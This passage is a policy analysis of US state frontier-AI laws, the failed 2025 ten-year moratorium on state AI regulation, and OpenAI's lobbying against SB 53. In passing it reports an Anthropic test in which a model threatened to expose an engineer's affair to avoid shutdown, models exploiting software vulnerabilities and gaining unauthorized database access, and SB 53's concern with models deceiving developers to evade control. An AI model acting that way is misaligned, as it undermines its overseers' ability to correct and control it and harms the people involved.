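Comparing the $6 million with revenue understates the burden on a company that is losing money. It is a larger share, 6 percent, of the cost of a training run at SB 53's threshold, which was roughly $100 million at 2024 prices. Expert staff time is also scarcer than money. A compliance officer can format a transparency report, but someone who understands the model has to assess whether it could help build a biological weapon, and developers would rather have such people doing research. The laws add less of this work than they seem to, because the leading developers had begun publishing frameworks and test results before any state required it. A developer that had not taken these steps would have much more to do.

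Costs would rise if each state had different requirements. If New York and Illinois each required a separate team of 20, the example's total would reach $18 million, or 3.6 percent of revenue. So far the laws overlap a lot, since New York amended its law in March 2026 to match most of California's. Illinois's annual audits will be an extra cost, though.

### Delayed releases and liability

OpenAI's argument is much stronger if state laws delay releases than if they only add compliance costs. By December 2026 the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best American models on public benchmarks. If a state law held up every American release by four weeks and Chinese developers kept to their schedules, the American lead would shrink by about a third. Unlike the cost of a compliance team, that loss would not become trivial as a company's revenue grew.

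If every American model comes out four weeks late, the public lead shrinks by four weeks in total, not by another four weeks with each release. It keeps shrinking only if the rule also delays work on the next model, for example by postponing training or depriving the company of revenue it needs for research. During the delay, the company can still use the finished model internally, and it can usually offer the model to the government before selling it to the public.

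SB 1047 could have caused the more serious kind of delay, because its duties began before training. It also imposed an open-ended duty of reasonable care, and after a catastrophe almost any amount of testing might look inadequate. A developer's lawyers would therefore have had good reason to ask for another month of tests or to advise against releasing the model. Estimates of compliance hours don't measure this caution, and a Chinese developer beyond the reach of American courts would not have felt it. This is the best version of the China argument, and it explains why Lehane asked for protection from liability as well as from paperwork.

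The same argument is weak against SB 53. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the legislature left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and the duties that applied before training. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says that SB 53 does not make developers liable for downstream harm. A developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, and can include the required information in a system card, the document on capabilities and safety tests that frontier developers already commonly issue with a new model.

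SB 53 could still delay a release in one way, because it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the company commits in its framework to finishing certain tests before releasing a model, skipping them violates state law. The company chose the tests, so it has little basis for blaming California for them. But the rule gives developers a reason to promise less, and promising less would weaken the law without helping China.

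CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, in general, the most demanding state bills failed to gain support and the ones that became law matched what the industry already did. Even the American Enterprise Institute, which had published criticism of SB 1047 and the New York bill, now accepts this approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

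No state frontier law was in force when Lehane wrote, so he could only predict delays. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so a developer that it has delayed can now report which model was delayed and by how many days. That would be better evidence than anything in the 2025 submission.

Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, thinks some pressure to slow down would be healthy. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he argues that a company whose competitors skip safety steps will feel pressure to skip them too, and that minimum standards relieve this pressure. His argument works well for competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would all have to meet the same standard, but it does not address a competitor that the standard does not bind in practice. His argument therefore requires either that the standard impose little burden or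 that American companies worry more about each other than about DeepSeek.

### What the American lead depends on

The three submissions give far more space to other factors in the race with China than to state laws. Google called a possible shortage of new energy "the core constraint" on building AI infrastructure in the near term. Anthropic spent most of a page on chip proposals, including a ban on selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip that American rules then allowed. It worried that smugglers could exploit a rule that let buyers in many countries order up to about $40 million worth of advanced chips without review. OpenAI also wanted export controls, along with power lines, data centers and access to copyrighted text.

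Chinese developers have described their problems similarly. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the American embargo on advanced chips was. Most of its American competitors have more money and more chips. Stanford HAI counted $109 billion of private investment in AI in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion in China, though this leaves out much of Chinese state spending. Talent is more evenly balanced. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 American institutions employed 42 percent of the world's top AI researchers and Chinese institutions 28 percent, but that nearly half of the world's top researchers had earned their first degree in China.

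Federal decisions affect most of these things more than any state safety law does. The federal government sets the rules on chip exports and visas for foreign researchers. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Requiring transparency reports in California seems very unlikely to help Chinese developers as much as a shipment of those chips would. States can stop power plant and data center projects for years by refusing permits, but SB 1047 and its successors did not regulate either kind of project.

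The timing also weakens Lehane's argument. He cited R1 as proof that the lead was narrowing, but R1 came out before any state frontier law took effect, so state laws cannot have caused the narrowing. He claimed only that they could make things worse in the future, which is still possible. But the lead evidently depends mainly on something else, since it narrowed so much without them.

### Would a smaller lead make Americans less safe?

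A lead in AI would probably improve a country's security to some degree, because its developers could find and repair weaknesses in its software before an adversary's models could exploit them. This matters more now than when Lehane wrote. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) reports that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Lehane was also concerned that Americans might come to rely on Chinese models in power grids and other critical infrastructure, and that the Chinese government could compel a developer to tamper with those models.

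Theft is the fastest way for a country to lose its lead in AI. Anthropic warned that the theft of even one frontier model could undermine the whole system of export controls, because the thief would get a model trained on chips he could not buy. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and lets them redact details that would endanger their own security or the nation's. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so its effect may be small. But it pushes developers toward better security, because a company with weak protection now has to either improve it or describe it in public. In this respect, the law could help preserve the lead that Lehane said such state laws would endanger.

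American rules also do nothing about dangerous foreign models. When Anthropic tested R1, the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct threat, but a later Chinese model that answered such questions as readily might be, and anyone could download it. Slowing OpenAI down or speeding it up would not make that model safer. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the federal government to evaluate foreign models for such dangers, which it can do with or without state laws.

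## The ten-year moratorium of 2025 and the patchwork argument

OpenAI had conceded in March 2025 that only Congress could override state AI laws. Two months later, House Republicans tried to do so on a much larger scale than OpenAI had proposed. They added a moratorium to President Trump's tax and spending bill that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems, partly with commercial AI. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

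The moratorium was in a budget reconciliation bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats. Most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd Rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if they have nothing to do with spending or revenue. Representative Jay Obernolte therefore told a House committee that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of spending the $500 million, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). That was an exaggeration, since the Commerce Department could buy software whether or not California regulated AI.

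### What the House text would have blocked

Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the House text, which covered any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems in interstate commerce. The text exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, as long as they imposed no "substantive design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability" or similar requirement.

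Frontier safety laws would have fallen under the ban. A duty to write and publish a safety framework is a documentation requirement, and SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have created civil liability. No state had enacted such a law by May 2025, but SB 53 was before the California legislature, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June while the Senate was debating the moratorium. The House text prohibited only enforcement, so the governors could still have signed both bills, but neither state could have enforced its law until 2035.

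IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that shortly before the vote, House leaders exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. Perversely, a state could have kept its rules on safety frameworks by making it a crime to break them. Senator Wiener had dropped SB 1047's criminal penalties in 2024 as a concession, which would have left the bill unenforceable under the House text.

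The text also left unclear whether the moratorium covered ordinary negligence law. It mentioned generally applicable laws that treat AI like other technology. Read literally, however, it exempted them only if their main purpose and effect was to help people deploy AI, which is not the purpose of negligence law. A court might have held that negligence law was still allowed because it does not "regulate" AI models. Until a court did so, a developer sued over a catastrophe could have argued that the moratorium barred the suit.

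### How the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

In June Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium to fit the Byrd Rule by making it a condition of federal broadband grants. The existing BEAD program had $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet service, and Cruz's bill added $500 million for AI infrastructure. His first version would have shut states that regulated AI out of the BEAD fund, while a later one was supposed to affect only the new money, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

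It was not clear that the later version did this. Arnold and Bullock concluded in a June 26 memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), that a court would most likely read the text as covering the whole $42.45 billion. They also noted that the text did not make the loss of grants the only penalty. Courts have let airlines sue to stop states from enforcing laws that the Airline Deregulation Act preempts, and Arnold and Bullock thought AI companies could probably do the same under Cruz's text. According to a section-by-section critique published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Utah, which had a broadband allocation of $317 million, would have had to certify that it was obeying the moratorium even if it took none of the new money.

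The moratorium's effect on frontier laws depended almost entirely on this drafting question. Divided equally, $500 million comes to $10 million per state, which California could easily have turned down to keep regulating. Its share of the older broadband money was nearly $1.9 billion, which would have been much harder to give up. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, approved the moratorium on the condition that the text plainly exclude the older money. But Arnold and Bullock found that both problems they had identified were still in the text on the afternoon of June 30, hours before the final vote.

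### The compromise and the vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium because it threatened her state's law against using AI to imitate musicians. On June 29 she announced a compromise with Cruz. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. The exemptions did not include frontier safety laws, so a state that took the money could not have enforced one until 2030.

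Even the exempted laws kept their exemption only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. One critic, in comments published by the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out that a law aimed at AI imitations of singers places nearly all of its burden on AI companies, so the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably have lost their exemption. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the text, arguing that it already preserved generally applicable laws and that the compromise only named some of them. This was true of consumer protection and civil rights law, but Tennessee's law was written with AI in mind, so the critic's argument was more convincing.

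Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote, according to Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. Opponents of the moratorium by then included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, Inside Privacy reported, and 520 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, had signed a letter against it.

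The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz urged senators to remove the provision once his deal had collapsed. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) opposes the moratorium but acknowledges that it failed because of its drafting and the reconciliation rules, not because nearly every senator rejects preemption. Blackburn spoke about children, artists and conservatives, and Cantwell about robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles. Catastrophic risk played little part in the defeat, even though the measure would have blocked nearly all state regulation of such risk, so the vote was not a judgment on frontier safety laws.

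### What OpenAI said

Sam Altman testified before Cruz's committee on May 8, six days before the House committee voted on the moratorium. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), does not mention state laws. During questioning, Senator Cynthia Lummis asked him what a patchwork would do to American competitiveness. Altman said it would be "quite bad" and that it was hard to imagine how OpenAI would comply with "50 different sets of regulation," according to the transcript published by Hendrix's outlet, Tech Policy Press. He wanted one light-touch federal framework.

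Cruz then asked all four witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one light federal approach "sounds great to me." Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was more supportive. He said giving the country time had worked for the internet, and that letting the federal government lead on product safety and pre-release reviews would help the industry grow.

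Altman had thus endorsed a federal framework, but the moratorium did not contain one. *The war is on for Congress’ AI law ban* says that OpenAI publicly lobbied for a moratorium and cited SB 1047 in doing so. OpenAI's March submission did cite SB 1047 but did not propose a general ten-year ban on state AI laws.

At the hearing, Altman also took a very different position from the one he held in 2023, when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. When Cruz asked him about a "heavy-handed" system of prior government approval, he said it would be "disastrous." He told Senator Brian Schatz that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned more about how the world works. He did not say what he had learned. By then, ChatGPT had grown to more than 500 million weekly users, so a delayed release would cost OpenAI much more than it would have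 in 2023.

### What Meta and Google did

Meta and Google said much less in public. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* called the ban a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its later *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) named Microsoft and Meta together. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to adopt the ban. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* notes that the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and AppleInsider reported that none of the four companies would comment.

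The evidence that these two companies supported the moratorium itself therefore comes from press reports of their lobbying, though several outlets agree. Google had asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models in its March submission, a narrower request. The most open support came from trade associations. Chip Pickering, the head of Incompas, whose members include all four companies, called the moratorium "the right policy at the right time for American leadership" and said it was just as important in the race against China.

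Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. That total covers every subject they lobbied on, including taxes, tariffs and antitrust, so it does not measure how hard any company pushed for the moratorium.

Another association, TechNet, had asked the White House for a moratorium specifically on state legislation about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted," according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. TechNet's members included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. As in the fight over SB 1047, Anthropic did not share the position of an association it belonged to.

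### Amodei's op-ed

This time Anthropic disagreed very publicly. On June 5, Dario Amodei published an essay against the moratorium in the New York Times. He began with an internal test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had looked for this behavior and disclosed it voluntarily, but he worried that companies might have less reason to disclose such findings as their models became more powerful.

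Amodei called the moratorium's aims understandable and said he sympathized with fears that inconsistent state laws would be burdensome and, especially, that they would weaken America against China. But he thought a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument," as Quartz quotes him, because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. He also objected that without a plan for federal action, the country would get "the worst of both worlds," with states unable to act and no national policy to fall back on.

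Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Frontier developers would have to adopt policies for testing their models and publish them, along with their plans for limiting catastrophic risk. Before releasing a model, they would have to explain what they had done in response to the test results. Until Congress acted, he wanted state laws to be similarly narrow. Like Altman, he accepted in principle that a federal standard could supersede state laws, but only if it bound developers.

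Amodei acknowledged that this rule would largely codify what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. Readers of Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025) called this regulatory capture, and one summed it up as "Don't let anyone do anything we wouldn't do." The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not explain why OpenAI and Google, which had the same practices and would have gained the same advantage over less careful rivals, did not campaign for the rule. A requirement limited to frontier developers would also have done little to keep small companies out.

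### The supporters' replies

Supporters of the moratorium answered each of Amodei's objections. On its length, Obernolte said he hoped it would not have to last the full ten years. On the lack of a federal rule, supporters said Congress needed time to write a good one. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of endorsements, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute called the moratorium "a pragmatic compromise that prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast." The National Retail Federation added that there was much to learn from the states already regulating AI, although the moratorium would have stopped those states from enforcing their laws.

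The moratorium's text did not require Congress to pass a federal law during the ten years. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers, but argued in a committee statement that the moratorium would give Congress another reason not to act urgently (Trahan (2025)). Her view of the incentives was the more plausible one, because a company that fears fifty state laws has a strong reason to accept a federal one. Once it is free of those laws for ten years, it has little to gain from a federal law and can oppose any bill it dislikes.

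The internet tax moratorium, Cruz's favorite precedent, supports Trahan's position more than his own. At the May hearing he praised Congress for passing a ten-year moratorium in 1998, but the original lasted three years. Congress then extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. It was also much narrower than Cruz's proposal, as Alvarez points out, because it concerned one well-defined activity, taxation. A ban on taxing internet access costs states revenue, but it does not leave a danger unregulated.

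Supporters had a stronger argument when they warned against writing detailed rules too early. Alvarez notes that large language models did not exist ten years before the moratorium to show how long a decade is in AI, but the same fact could equally show how quickly a detailed statute goes out of date. But this is an argument for flexible laws or laws that expire, and it applies less to the narrow transparency laws that Amodei recommended than to most others.

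### How many state laws were there?

Supporters usually illustrated the patchwork with a count of bills. Early in 2025 they cited 741 pending in the states, and OpenAI's March submission asked for relief from "781 and counting." By the summer the usual figure was 1,000. Most bills never become law, so these counts were a poor measure of what companies had to obey. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* combined enacted and pending bills in its figure of about 1,000.

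| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| AI bills pending in the states, March 2025 (OpenAI) | 781 |
| AI bills pending in the states, July 2025 (Reason) | nearly 1,000 |
| State AI laws in force, July 2025 (Reason) | nearly 100 |
| State laws enacted on catastrophic risk from frontier models, July 2025 | 0 |
| The same, December 2025 | 2 |

The July figures come from the libertarian magazine Reason's report on the vote, *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. For all of 2025, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted or enacted, so roughly one bill in ten succeeded. The two frontier laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were about 0.2 percent of the bills. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) counts five states that had passed significant AI laws by August.

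Legislators also tend to narrow bills before passing them. The March commentary in Bloomberg Government supporting OpenAI's request gave three main examples of broad state regulation outside California: a Colorado law, a Virginia bill and a Texas bill. Virginia's governor had vetoed the Virginia bill a week earlier. Texas legislators replaced theirs with a much narrower one, and Colorado postponed the start of its law.

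TechCrunch found that most of the laws that passed covered particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes, hiring, health care and elections. Some of these laws do apply to frontier developers. For example, a California statute signed in 2024 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Some state AI laws therefore bound OpenAI or Meta in 2025, but far fewer than 781, and none of them dealt with catastrophic risk.

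TechCrunch asked Lehane and his colleagues at OpenAI to name a state law that had hindered the company's technology or its releases. It also asked why fifty sets of rules would be too complex for a company whose products might soon automate much white-collar work. The second question is a little unfair, because a company would still be liable for misreading a statute even if its chatbot could summarize all fifty. The first question is the right one to ask, since Lehane's only example in March had been SB 1047, which was vetoed.

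The bill counts do measure one cost. A company has to track the pending bills that might affect it, and lobby against the worst of them, without knowing which will pass. That takes lawyers and lobbyists in many state capitals, whom a large developer can afford more easily than a startup can.

### When differing rules add cost

Fifty laws need not cost fifty times as much as one. Suppose that complying with one state's law takes *h* hours a year, and that the company can reuse a share *s* of that work in every other state. If *n* states have such laws, the total is:

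*h* × [1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)]

Suppose a company needs 1,000 hours to comply with the first state's law, and all 50 states pass similar laws. If it can reuse 90 percent of that work in each of the other states, the total is 5,900 hours, or $885,000 at $150 an hour. If it can reuse none of it, the total is 50,000 hours, or $7.5 million. Overlap between the laws therefore matters much more than their number, and a count of bills doesn't measure overlap.

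State laws overlap heavily when they differ only in how strict they are. If one state gives a developer 15 days to report an incident and another gives it 72 hours, the company can report everywhere within 72 hours. A safety framework detailed enough for the most demanding state will usually satisfy the others. The company then follows the strictest rule everywhere, and the extra work from the weaker laws is mostly reading them and filing the same document in several places.

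Costs rise when states require different things, such as an audit in one and a specific reporting format in another, because the company has to do all of them. They rise most when laws conflict. If one state required a model to refuse certain medical questions and another prohibited such refusals, the developer would have to offer a different version in each state or leave one. Such conflicts are possible for chatbots, which a company can adjust for each user's location, but they are less likely for laws on catastrophic risk, because no state has an interest in requiring a developer to skip its biological-weapons tests. Even identical laws can come to require different things over time, as courts and attorneys general in different states interpret them differently.

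A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so if California regulates training, as SB 1047 would have, every state gets a model trained under California's rules. The Bloomberg Government commentary objected that California could "effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country." This objection is serious, because people in other states can't vote for California's legislators, but it differs from the patchwork argument and partly contradicts it. If California sets the rule for everyone, companies face one demanding standard instead of fifty different ones, and their complaint is about who writes the rule and how strict it is.

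Some of the supporters' other examples had nothing to do with frontier bills, which set rules for models rather than physical infrastructure. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee, mentioned data centers that draw power from another state. Michael Intrator, chief executive of the data center company CoreWeave, told senators that a state's rules could trap an investment there because a data center cannot move.

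Representative Laurel Lee said that small companies, unlike large ones, could not handle a patchwork. This is the most convincing form of the patchwork argument, and even Alvarez allows that small firms' concerns "may not be baseless." A ten-person company that sells hiring software in thirty states may struggle with thirty sets of rules on discrimination and disclosure. But small companies' difficulties are a poor argument against laws that apply only to developers training the largest models. The moratorium covered both kinds of law, so those difficulties helped to justify relief for the largest companies.

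### What happened with privacy

Privacy is the closest parallel, and both sides used it. Without a comprehensive federal law, about twenty states have passed their own privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include many technology companies, estimated that if all fifty states passed such laws, businesses could spend more than $1 trillion over ten years complying with other states' laws. The figure is large partly because privacy laws cover many ordinary businesses that hold customers' data, whereas only a few companies train frontier models.

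Large companies have dealt with much of the variation by following the strictest rule. Brad Smith told the Senate hearing that most American companies of any size follow practices across the United States that comply with European privacy law, because "It's just more efficient." Smith was arguing that America should adopt its own standards before others set them, but his example also undercuts the claim that companies cannot cope with differing laws, since a large company that can run its American business on European rules can probably manage a few similar state laws on safety frameworks.

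Data breach laws are a harder example for defenders of state regulation. California was the first state to require companies to notify people whose data had been stolen, and by 2018 all fifty states had such laws, with different deadlines and definitions of personal data. A company that loses customer records still has to check which laws apply, usually in the middle of an emergency. Reporting AI safety incidents could become just as complicated if many states passed their own rules. But if Congress had banned state breach laws for ten years in 2003, many Americans would never have learned that someone had stolen their data.

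Alvarez blames the patchwork on the industry, which she says opposed the federal privacy bills that would have replaced many state laws. This is partly true, but politicians also objected. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act passed its House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, then stalled partly because Nancy Pelosi and other Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger law. Preemption is hard to pass even when a bill contains real federal protections, because the states with the strongest laws have the most to lose.

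Congress handled car emissions more neatly. The Clean Air Act sets a national standard but lets California apply for permission to set a stricter one, which other states may copy, and more than a dozen have. Manufacturers have faced at most two sets of rules, while California has still been able to try stricter ones. A similar arrangement for frontier AI would answer most of the patchwork argument, but it would require a federal standard, which the 2025 moratorium did not include.

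## SB 53: federal agreements as a substitute for state compliance

On August 11, 2025, six weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom and asked California to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they had made certain commitments to federal or European authorities. This offered a way around state rules that did not need an act of Congress. He did not name SB 53, Senator Wiener's successor to SB 1047, but SB 53 was the state's main bill on frontier models, and Newsom would have to sign or veto it if it passed.

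### What SB 53 requires

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and revised it after Newsom's expert working group reported in June (Lima-Strong, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*, 2025). The group had recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. The Senate gave the bill final approval on September 13, 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29. In his signing message, quoted by Industry Insider, he said the law would help the state "protect public safety, cybersecurity and national security." In 2024, Jason Kwon had cited national security as a reason for states to stay out of AI safety regulation.

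California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes lawful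 activity of the federal government. Anthropic had asked for a similar exclusion in SB 1047 but did not get it.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But few events qualify. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, whereas under SB 53 a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this kind of narrowing among the late amendments. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to tell California. An incident can count without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test,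 in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, even if their employer has broken no law. Other employees who discover the same danger have only the weaker protection of California's general whistleblower law.

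Only the attorney general can sue for violations of the disclosure and reporting rules, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, but those with less revenue must still report incidents and publish a basic transparency report.

### What Lehane asked Newsom to do

*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) recommended that California consider a developer compliant if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and the CAISI agreements let federal staff test a company's models. Lehane did not ask for a veto.

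OpenAI had already signed both a federal testing agreement and the EU's AI code, so it would have complied with SB 53 before legislators finished writing the bill. Anthropic had signed a testing agreement on the same day as OpenAI in August 2024, and Google was among the code's first signatories. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta, however, had refused to sign the code, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI."

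This was close to the exchange Lehane had offered the White House in March, a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return for relief from state law. California's legislature could grant this relief by itself, whereas the March proposal would have needed Congress.

Lehane called his proposal harmonization. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds called it a "safe harbor" from California's rules and an attempt at regulatory arbitrage, which Lehane had in March accused state laws of creating. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day with an introduction that began with the patchwork argument that some of the 1,000 bills in state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety. Lehane also repeated the China argument in much the same form as in March.

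He also asked the state to spare startups and warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation." The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA) has made housing much harder to build. It delays projects because public agencies must review their environmental effects before approving them, and opponents can then sue over the review. SB 53 doesn't require an agency to approve a model before release, and it doesn't let neighbors or competitors sue to enforce its disclosure rules.

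Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote that the letter was "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53 and AI policy generally," according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. The letter's passage on startups supports the charge that it was misleading. The bill's revenue threshold was $100 million when Lehane wrote, and a company above that threshold that could also afford to train a model with 10^26 operations was not a struggling startup. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million.

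Besides writing letters, OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to subpoena Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. It requested "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI," as quoted in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025). Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding Encode, which had supported his side in court. That could explain a subpoena about funding, but hardly a request for everything Calvin had on a state bill. Lehane sent his letter to Newsom seven weeks before the signing, while legislators could still amend the text, although The New Republic reported that OpenAI made its request after the bill became law.

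### The Space Race and the claim about testing

In his letter, Lehane asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulations had burdened California's aerospace and technology industries. OpenAI, in its introduction to the letter, instead described the obstacle as "state-by-state regulations impeding transistor innovation."

The history of the Space Race gives his argument little support. The race was a federal program in which the government was the customer. It bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, and NASA wrote the specifications for the Apollo spacecraft and inspected the work. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for some twenty months while its contractor in Downey, California, redesigned the spacecraft, and the United States still reached the moon first. Local regulation also continued during the race. In 1966,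 Los Angeles County, which includes Downey, restricted the solvents that factories could release into the air.

The comparison also assumes that California's rules would impede innovation, which is the point in dispute. A closer parallel to SB 53 would be a law requiring Apollo's contractors to publish their safety plans and report serious accidents. Such a law might have exposed military secrets, but SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect national security.

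Lehane also claimed that bodies such as CAISI can do testing "that a state simply cannot do," because it requires sensitive information and national-security expertise. This is true of some tests, as Kwon had been right about nuclear weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements now support testing in classified environments. CAISI's role was more modest in August 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued that June, had assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with the defense and intelligence agencies.

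SB 53, like SB 1047, leaves testing to developers, so California does not need the capacity to test models itself. A developer can comply with SB 53 and also give CAISI its model for testing. The law requires a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Federal testing would make that summary more reassuring but would not replace it.

### SB 53 beside its proposed substitutes

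| | SB 53 | CAISI agreement | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every frontier developer, with most duties on the large ones | Developers that choose to sign | Developers that choose to sign, though the AI Act binds the others too |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Give federal evaluators access to models | Write and follow a safety framework, assess models, report serious incidents |
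| Who can enforce it | California's attorney general | No regulator | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| What the public sees | The framework and a summary of each new model's risk assessments | Whatever CAISI or the company decides to publish | Summaries, where these are necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Who can withdraw | No covered developer | The company or the agency | Any signatory, though the AI Act still applies |

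The CAISI agreement is a poor substitute for complying with SB 53. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, which they did not have to follow, and NIST's 2026 announcement still refers to "voluntary product improvements." Sam Altman welcomed the 2024 agreement by saying it was "important that this happens at the national level." TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* read this as a dig at SB 1047 and noted that companies would face penalties for breaking the state law but not for breaking a voluntary memorandum.

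Suppose CAISI found that a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent. Under Lehane's proposal, the developer could release the model anyway and still comply with California law, and Californians might never learn of the finding. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of its own assessments and to follow whatever its framework says about such a finding, and it prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

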